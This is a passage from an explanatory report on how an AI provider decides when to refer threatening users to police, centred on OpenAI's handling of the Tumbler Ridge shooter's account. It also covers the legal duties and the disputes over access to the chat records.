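The best-known dispute about escalation concerned danger to people rather than an attack on an AI system. On 10 February 2026, a shooter killed eight people and wounded 27 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, according to the Government of British Columbia (2026). OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 but hadn't told the police.

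In a letter to the Canadian minister Evan Solomon, OpenAI explained that an automated system had detected the account and human reviewers had considered whether to refer it. They banned it for violating the usage policy. The detector and the first escalation had both worked, but the reviewers didn't refer the account because they didn't find the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI then required.

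"Credible" and "imminent" are separate tests, since a person may be seriously considering violence that is months away. The shooting took place more than seven months after the ban. A ban also stops the provider from monitoring the person through that account. Global News reported that OpenAI later found a second account linked to the shooter. OpenAI acknowledged that it would have reported the original activity under its newer criteria.

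OpenAI had already loosened those criteria several months before the letter, Global News reported, with advice from mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the current process:

1. Automated systems flag a conversation or an account.
2. A trained reviewer reads the conversation in context and dismisses the case, bans the user or escalates it.
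3. Investigators assess the more serious cases against structured criteria.
4. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to others.

The risk must still be imminent and credible, but the user no longer has to discuss a target, a method and a time. The change is reasonable because few people who plan violence will describe all three to a chatbot. But reviewers will also refer more people to the police who would never have hurt anyone. Suppose reviewers see 10,000 worrying accounts, of which five belong to people who will commit serious violence. If they refer four of the five and 2% of the others, the police will receive about 204 reports, about 200 of them on people who weren't going to attack anybody.

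Four prevented attacks might easily justify 200 unnecessary inquiries. But armed police at the door can frighten or endanger someone in a mental health crisis, and people who fear a report may stop talking about violent thoughts. The benefit also depends on whether the police can do anything useful with a chat log. The earlier method of comparing harms applies here, but the provider doesn't control what the police do with its report.

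As an intermediate step, OpenAI may notify parents who have linked their account to a teenager's if reviewers see signs of acute distress, and in April it was planning a feature that lets adults name a trusted contact. These measures are for users who may harm themselves, and a relative may not be the right person to assess a threat to others. A direct line to a specialist police team could help more, because an officer could advise on a doubtful case before anyone visits the user. Barrie 360 reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had agreed to set up a direct point of contact with the Royal Canadian Mounted Police.

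Governments could also set the threshold by law. BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police* reports that Solomon did not think a law requiring such reports would stifle innovation. In the EU, Article 18 of the Digital Services Act already requires a host to tell the authorities promptly when it becomes aware of information that raises suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life or safety. The suspected crime need not be imminent or planned in detail. As with the Act's other duties, it is uncertain how far this one covers private conversations with a chatbot.

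Access to the records is now in dispute. British Columbia has sued OpenAI in California, and its attorney general said the company had refused to share the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). The province's privacy commissioner separately ordered OpenAI to produce information about its policies and the shooter's interactions with its products. *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reported on 30 October that OpenAI had asked a court to review that order. People outside the company can't judge whether its reviewers applied a bad threshold correctly or missed a threat that already met it until one of them can read the conversations.
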